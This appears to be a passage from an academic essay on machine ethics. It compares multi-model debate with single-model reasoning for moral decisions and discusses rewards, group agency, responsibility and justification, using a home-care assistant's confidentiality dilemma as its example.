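Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, objects that systems like Dognin and colleagues' apply weights learned from similar cases, even though deliberation can reveal that the case is different. For example, the learned balance between privacy and family no longer applies once deliberation reveals that a daughter is her mother's legal representative. Yaacov proposes a slow system that generates arguments from many ethical perspectives, looks for overlooked facts and weighs the reasons in plain language. A universal layer would exclude indefensible positions, and a local layer would add cultural norms and learn how to weigh what remains. The slow system would then train faster models for urgent decisions.

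This is a conceptual proposal without an experiment. Its main example is a robot caring for a confused man who violently resists essential treatment. The robot settles on minimal sedation, gentle guidance and reassurance. Yaacov argues that this response could only emerge from several perspectives, but that claim seems too strong, because one model told to consider safety, autonomy and trust might suggest the same response. The fast models are also a weak point, since they would learn the slow system's conclusions without reproducing its full reasoning.

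*KITA AI* (2026) leaves the last step to people. It gives each agent a social identity and an ethical framework, has the agents debate a public policy, and reports any remaining disagreement and the likely outcomes under several value systems. This approach suits advising a government better than a decision the assistant must make while the daughter waits.

### One model with the same computation

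Debate looks best when compared with a single answer. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three small language models debating for three rounds beat a single answer by 3.3 percentage points on school maths and by 6.6 on a broad test of knowledge. But debate had no advantage over a majority vote among nine independent attempts by one model. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total.

More thinking time for a single model can have the same effect. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi breaks down the results of Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, which tested models on questions that require several linked facts. Debate led by 7.7 points with 100 thinking tokens, but that budget was small enough to cut the reasoning short. A single model led by 1.2 points at 500 tokens and by 2.3 to 3.5 points from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. However, Tran and Kiela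 prompted the debaters to pass on only their final answers, so the models had no arguments to learn from. Debate might have done better if they had exchanged reasons.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), however, found that on hard exam questions, debate beat a vote over one model's answers by 1.3 points with similar computation, and a layered system that merges different models' answers beat the vote by 2.7 points. These gains are small, but they show that a single model isn't always better when computation is equal.

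Legal questions are closer to moral ones, since they often involve competing considerations. In *L-MAD* (2026), debate helped on average, but it added little for the strongest models and made a weak one worse. *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień, 2026) found that groups performed about as well as single models overall but gave significantly different answers. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), deliberation was no more useful when the models disagreed. On the questions that divided them most, a simpler baseline scored 71.3% and one of the deliberation methods scored 15.1%. The benchmark did not include the most advanced models.

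For moral questions, a better prompt may give a single model many of the benefits of a panel. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, told models that before choosing an action they should name a protagonist, list everyone with a stake in the outcome, predict consequences two steps ahead and state what they did not know. Across 100 everyday dilemmas and four models, the share of answers that considered at most one affected person fell from as much as 31% to under 1%, and the share that expressed no uncertainty fell from as much as 72% to between 1% and 24%. These figures describe the reasoning and not the quality of the verdicts, but one of the main reasons to use a panel is to notice neglected people.

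Keshmirian and colleagues did not give their single models extra computation or a prompt like this. They compared six rounds of discussion with one private reflection, so they can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of extra thought.

### Why copies add less than independent judges

A majority vote among copies of one model mainly removes random errors. Suppose the copies err independently. If the model judges a certain kind of case correctly 60% of the time, a majority of nine copies will be right 73% of the time, but if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 27% of the time. Voting strengthens whichever verdict the model already tends to give, and all the copies have that tendency because they had the same training.

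Using different models helps a team correct its mistakes. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, teams of different models overturned 63.7% of their wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of the same model. But Kim and colleagues found that different models still share many of their mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) estimates that three forecasting models are equivalent to only about 1.3 independent ones.

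Conformity can then remove the models' remaining differences. If GPT-4.1 reads Claude's verdict before giving its own, its agreement is weaker evidence than if it had reached the same verdict alone. Designers can reduce this problem by recording every model's verdict before the discussion starts. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) recommends that evaluations track whether evidence, uncertainty and legitimate disagreement survive the discussion, which a final vote does not show.

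Discussion among models also cannot supply a fact that all of them lack. Three copies of the assistant might debate for six rounds about what the patient would want her daughter to know, but one copy could find out more by asking the patient.

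## Would a coordinated system be making moral judgements?

A home-care assistant could give acceptable verdicts in every test without making moral judgements, because a moral judgement includes the reasons for the verdict. Some objections to the claim that machines make moral judgements apply however many parts a machine has. Others are reasons to prefer one design over another, usually one that ties its verdicts to particular facts. A system with several parts won't necessarily do this, and it can be harder to say whose judgement its final verdict is.

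### What a reward can represent

Knoks and Slavkovik ask what kind of moral claim a reward could represent, and they distinguish four main kinds. They use metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies notions such as "right" and "good" across morality, self-interest and other domains.

| Kind of claim | Example | Can a reward represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rightness | It is wrong to tell the daughter | Only indirectly, through the best policy |
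| Goodness | Telling her is good for the patient's care | Yes, but in only one respect |
| Fittingness | Silence is an appropriate response to the patient's refusal | Only indirectly, through the best policy |
| Reasons | The refusal is a reason against telling | Partly, as one reason of no particular kind |

Goodness comes in degrees and has a neutral point, whereas an act is either right or wrong. A reward also comes in degrees, so it can't stand for rightness by itself. A designer can count an act as right if the policy with the highest total reward includes it. Waking the patient might then be bad in itself but right overall, because it lets the assistant ask her. But this standard is very strict. If asking now leads to a total of 8.0 and asking after lunch leads to 7.9, asking after lunch is wrong, though most people would accept either. The designer could allow a margin, but would have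 to decide how wide it should be.

Fittingness is harder to recover because it depends on what the agent responds to. The donor who chose Doctors Without Borders for its doctors' brown eyes did a good thing but responded to the wrong fact. A policy specifies only which action the agent takes in each state. Two assistants might follow the same policy and earn the same reward even if one stays silent because the patient refused and the other does so to save battery power.

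A negative reward could count as a reason against an act. But Knoks and Slavkovik point out that there are usually several reasons for and against the same act, and that different kinds of reasons, such as promises and harms, may not simply add up. The formula for the reward can refer to a reason such as the patient's refusal, but the agent receives only the resulting number, so the designer may have a reason that the agent lacks.

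They then assess three systems, starting with Abel and colleagues' Cake or Death. Its reward is explicitly moral, so one can meaningfully call the agent's actions right or wrong. But they object that the agent asks first because asking has the highest expected reward, and that this policy is moral only incidentally. The objection seems too harsh, because the doctor who prescribes the safe third drug also chooses by expected results. If the reward really measures morality, maximising its expected value looks like ordinary moral caution.

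The second system is Noothigattu and colleagues' Pac-Man, which switches between a policy for winning and a policy learned from players who spared the ghosts. The second policy's rewards include a penalty of about 0.97 for eating a ghost, but also 0.003 for eating a dot and 0.55 for clearing all the dots. Knoks and Slavkovik object that these rewards mix morality with success in the game, so there is no principled basis for calling the agent's behaviour moral. An observer can still judge the behaviour by an outside standard, but the "ethical" policy does not itself contain a moral standard.

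The third system, by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, has a vector reward whose values are strictly ranked. They prefer this design because it can represent an act as good in one respect and bad in another. But the ranking is the same in every situation, even though a promise that matters less than a child's life might outweigh some other concern. The ranking also includes "achievement", the agent's own goal, which can go anywhere except first. If a home-care assistant ranked confidentiality first, its chores second and the patient's comfort third, it would finish the washing-up before bringing her a blanket.

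A vector reward therefore allows an act to be good in more than one respect. It doesn't solve the problem of fittingness, since two agents can still earn identical vectors for different reasons. Whether the act is right also still depends on the combination rule, which has to turn several matters of degree into one verdict.

### Helping as the cost rises

To tell apart two agents that behave alike for different reasons, a tester has to find a situation in which they would behave differently. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, tried to do this by making helping require a greater sacrifice. Their example is a charity volunteer who may only want to impress a date. If the volunteer stops coming once the date works elsewhere, that was probably the motive. Someone who helps for moral reasons should be slower to stop as the sacrifice grows.

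In their experiment, two agents gathered fruit in a simulated world. The tall agent could pick from trees and shrubs and digest any fruit. The short agent could reach only shrubs, failed to grasp the fruit 70% of the time, and could digest only yellow fruit. The tall agent could not see which fruit was yellow, so the short agent had to show which fruit it needed by trying to pick it. The researchers counted it as help when the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked and dropped it, and the short agent ate it.

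They made helping a greater sacrifice by putting a desert between the yellow fruit and the red. The tall agent could not eat while crossing, so a wider desert meant going longer without eating in order to help. They trained the agents with deserts of up to size 15 and tested them with deserts of up to size 20.

The short agent earned rewards only for eating. The tall agent's reward was

r′ = r − β × max(T − S, 0)

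Here r is the tall agent's reward for eating at that moment, T and S are running totals of the tall and short agents' rewards, with older rewards counting for less, and β sets the penalty for being ahead. If T is 10 and S is 6, the tall agent loses 3 points when β is 0.75 and 1 point when β is 0.25. If helping narrows the gap from 4 to 2, the penalty falls by 1.5 points when β is 0.75 and by 0.5 points when β is 0.25.

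The researchers trained three tall agents, with β at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. As the desert widened, the agent with the largest penalty consistently helped more than the middle one, and the agent with the smallest penalty stopped helping.

This shows that a stronger dislike of being ahead made helping less sensitive to cost, roughly as one would expect from the formula, but not that any agent had a moral motive. Mao and colleagues set two conditions for judging that one agent behaves more morally than another: it must be less sensitive to cost when morality is at stake, and it must still respond to cost when it isn't. They tested only the first, and they acknowledge that they cannot yet conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition. The most helpful agent might just be inflexible. The researchers think the agents would probably have acted the same way even if there had been no short agent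 to help.

Passing both conditions would be better evidence, but it would not establish the tall agent's motive. One could describe the agent as caring about fairness, or as avoiding a penalty that also shrinks if it eats less itself. The experiment also doesn't favour several subsystems, because the tall agent learned from one number that included the other agent's rewards and had no dedicated moral component. If such an agent passed both conditions, that would be a success for single-objective training.

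A tester could use the same method on the home-care assistant by making it wait longer before it can ask the patient, perhaps because she is asleep until evening. The tester would then compare how long the assistant waits to ask her with how long it spends trying to find her favourite tea before giving up. If it waits hours for both, it may just be persistent.

A design that works from explicit reasons allows a more direct test. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes an architecture that learns explicit rules from a moral judge's corrections, as Dargasz's package-delivering robot does. An inspector could remove the rule about refusal and check whether the assistant's behaviour changes. However, the design assumes that someone has specified, for every situation, which first steps would fulfil each obligation. For the home-care assistant, that person would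 have to realise in advance that recommending a support group can reveal a diagnosis.

### Whose judgement is it?

In the discursive dilemma, a panel that votes on the premises can reach a verdict that most of its members reject. With a third premise, such as that the patient would benefit from her daughter knowing, the panel can reach a verdict that all of its members reject. If each of three evaluators rejects a different premise, all three oppose telling the daughter. But each premise still has two votes, so the assistant tells her, acting on a judgement that none of the evaluators holds.

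Philosophers have studied the same problem in companies, courts and states. List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that some organised groups really are agents. Social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without attributing goals and beliefs to them, and he takes this as provisional evidence that they have both. A group's views depend on its members' views, but not issue by issue, so a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. A group whose members disagree can still be an agent, provided that explaining its behaviour still requires treating it as one.

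List requires an agent to have states that represent how things are, states that represent goals, and the ability to act on both. The pedestrians on a street do not form an agent, and villagers who cooperate on a project may remain separate agents. On this view, a panel that votes once and keeps no record is a poor candidate. An assistant is a much better one if it stores the finding that the patient can no longer make her own decisions, relies on it when the doctor rings, and revises it if the patient recovers.

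*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes the opposing view, that groups have only "aggregated" agency, which belongs to their members, and never "conglomerated" agency, which would belong to the group itself. On this view, the members of a human committee still make judgements, but no one does if a machine's evaluators are only scoring formulas. If the panel is one language model with five prompts, however, it may be more natural to treat the whole model as the agent, like a person considering a problem from several sides.

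Human ambivalence suggests what such unity might involve. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner but has to save a drowning child. Saving the child is right, but the promise is still a reason, and it helps explain why the rescuer feels a need to apologise. The losing consideration continues to affect the same person's behaviour. If a machine discards the losing scores after each vote, they cannot affect what it does next. After keeping the diagnosis private, a better assistant would still respond to the daughter's need by offering other help and perhaps raising the subject with her mother again. Separate values make this easier to design, but a single reward could also encourage it if the state recorded what the daughter still needed.

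Single models also have the problem of ownership. A reward model trained on thousands of people's comparisons may favour an answer that none of those people would have chosen. This kind of result can be detected from a panel's records but not from a single score.

Ownership also matters when something goes wrong. List recalls the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found the company careless from top to bottom, but the courts never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. A panel could create a similar gap in responsibility. If it wrongly disclosed the diagnosis, the teams that built the welfare and confidentiality evaluators could each show that their own part had worked as specified.

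List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, defends holding a company itself responsible, over and above its members. His later paper says that to be held responsible, an entity must be able to make judgements about right and wrong and respond to them, have the information it needs, and control its choice. He suggests that regulators should permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system meets these three conditions or its legal representatives take over full responsibility. A published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. It also doubts that agreements to transfer liability would be enough by themselves.

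List accepts that people are responsible for a system insofar as they operate, authorise or design it. In a system with several parts, the designers include whoever chose the combination rule. If every evaluator works as specified and the verdict is still wrong, the choice of rule is the obvious thing to examine.

### Is a list of scores a reason?

As Vamplew and colleagues argue, an assistant with separate scores can at least report the trade-off it made in telling the daughter, 10 for welfare against 0 for confidentiality. But they did not test whether such explanations help anyone.

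The patient could reasonably find the report unsatisfactory, because it explains how the assistant reached its decision without showing that the decision was justified. According to Knoks and Slavkovik, justifying a verdict means citing the reasons that bear on it, such as the patient's refusal. Explaining why a refusal matters at all requires an ethical theory. A Kantian might appeal to respect for her dignity, and a utilitarian to the harm that disclosure would cause. People can therefore agree that her refusal counts against disclosure without agreeing on why.

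The scores provide even less than that. A confidentiality score of 0 does not record what the patient said, and she would dispute the weight given to welfare.

People, too, often justify a decision only by stating a priority, as when a doctor says that the patient's care mattered more. Knoks and Slavkovik note that someone who serves a vegan lunch can say "I thought it was the right thing to do" and satisfy most of us, while a machine that gave the same answer would not. This difference in standards may be justified because we can argue with the person. List uses Philip Pettit's term "conversable" for agents whom others can challenge with reasons and who can answer with reasons. If the patient objects that she refused on Tuesday, a conversable assistant would recognise that this matters and reconsider. An assistant that can only repeat its scores would need an engineer to change them.

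The rule-based design of Baum and colleagues comes closer to giving reasons. Suppose one rule forbids disclosure if the patient refuses, and a higher-priority rule requires a warning if someone is in serious danger. If a patient with a dangerous infection refuses disclosure and her daughter is at risk, the assistant can cite these facts and explain that the danger took priority over the refusal. Baum and colleagues argue that methods based on moral rewards lack this kind of justification and assume that moral quality is measurable.

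But the priority has the same weakness as a numerical weight, because the assistant can cite it without being able to defend it. If the rules conflict and neither has priority, the algorithm chooses one consistent set of obligations at random. The assistant could then give a reason for warning the daughter but no reason for warning her instead of staying silent. That may be acceptable if both acts are permissible, but much less so if the designers never considered the conflict.

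Their distinction between internal and external justification also helps in reviewing mistakes. An act is internally justified if the reasons the agent has favour it, and externally justified if the reasons that actually exist favour it. If the patient withdrew her refusal while the assistant was switched off, its continued silence might be justified only internally. An inspector could see from a record of reasons that the assistant lacked a fact, but could not tell from a low disclosure score whether the cause was missing information or a bad priority.

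A single language model can also write "because she refused" and discuss the matter afterwards. It is hard to know whether the refusal determined its verdict, and none of the 69 papers that Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed tested this. The argument from justification therefore favours designs whose stated reasons control what they do, and it gives no advantage to a panel of language models that votes first and writes an explanation afterwards.

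### Objections to every machine

AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* defines moral judgements as judgements about what is right or good "in a non-reductive sense". By this definition, judging that disclosure is wrong differs from predicting that most people would disapprove of it or calculating that it would score badly. An agent with one reward fails this standard if its verdict means only that an act scores highest, as does a panel if its verdict means only that an act won the vote.

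Other sceptics think that moral agency requires consciousness, for instance on the grounds that nobody can understand wrongness without feeling moral emotions. Semler (2025) replies in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that the main capacities for moral agency do not require subjective experience. These are the abilities to act, to have moral concepts, to respond to moral reasons and to understand morality. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, yet the belief can lead someone to pack a passport. Having a moral concept means being able to use it in sophisticated ways, which plausibly includes telling moral rules from conventions. To make that distinction, the assistant would have to treat revealing a diagnosis as a different kind of mistake from using the wrong form of address.

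Semler claims that a machine could have these capacities without consciousness in the sense of felt experience, but not that current systems have them. Whether or not Semler is right, the dispute gives no reason to prefer several subsystems to one.

However, Semler accepts that moral agency requires "access consciousness", meaning that information is available for use in memory, reasoning and other processes. This requirement does affect design. Suppose the confidentiality evaluator detects the patient's refusal but passes on only a score of 0 for telling her daughter. The part of the assistant that plans the next conversation then has no record of the refusal, and may mention the diagnosis to her son. To avoid this, the evaluators have to share the facts behind their scores.
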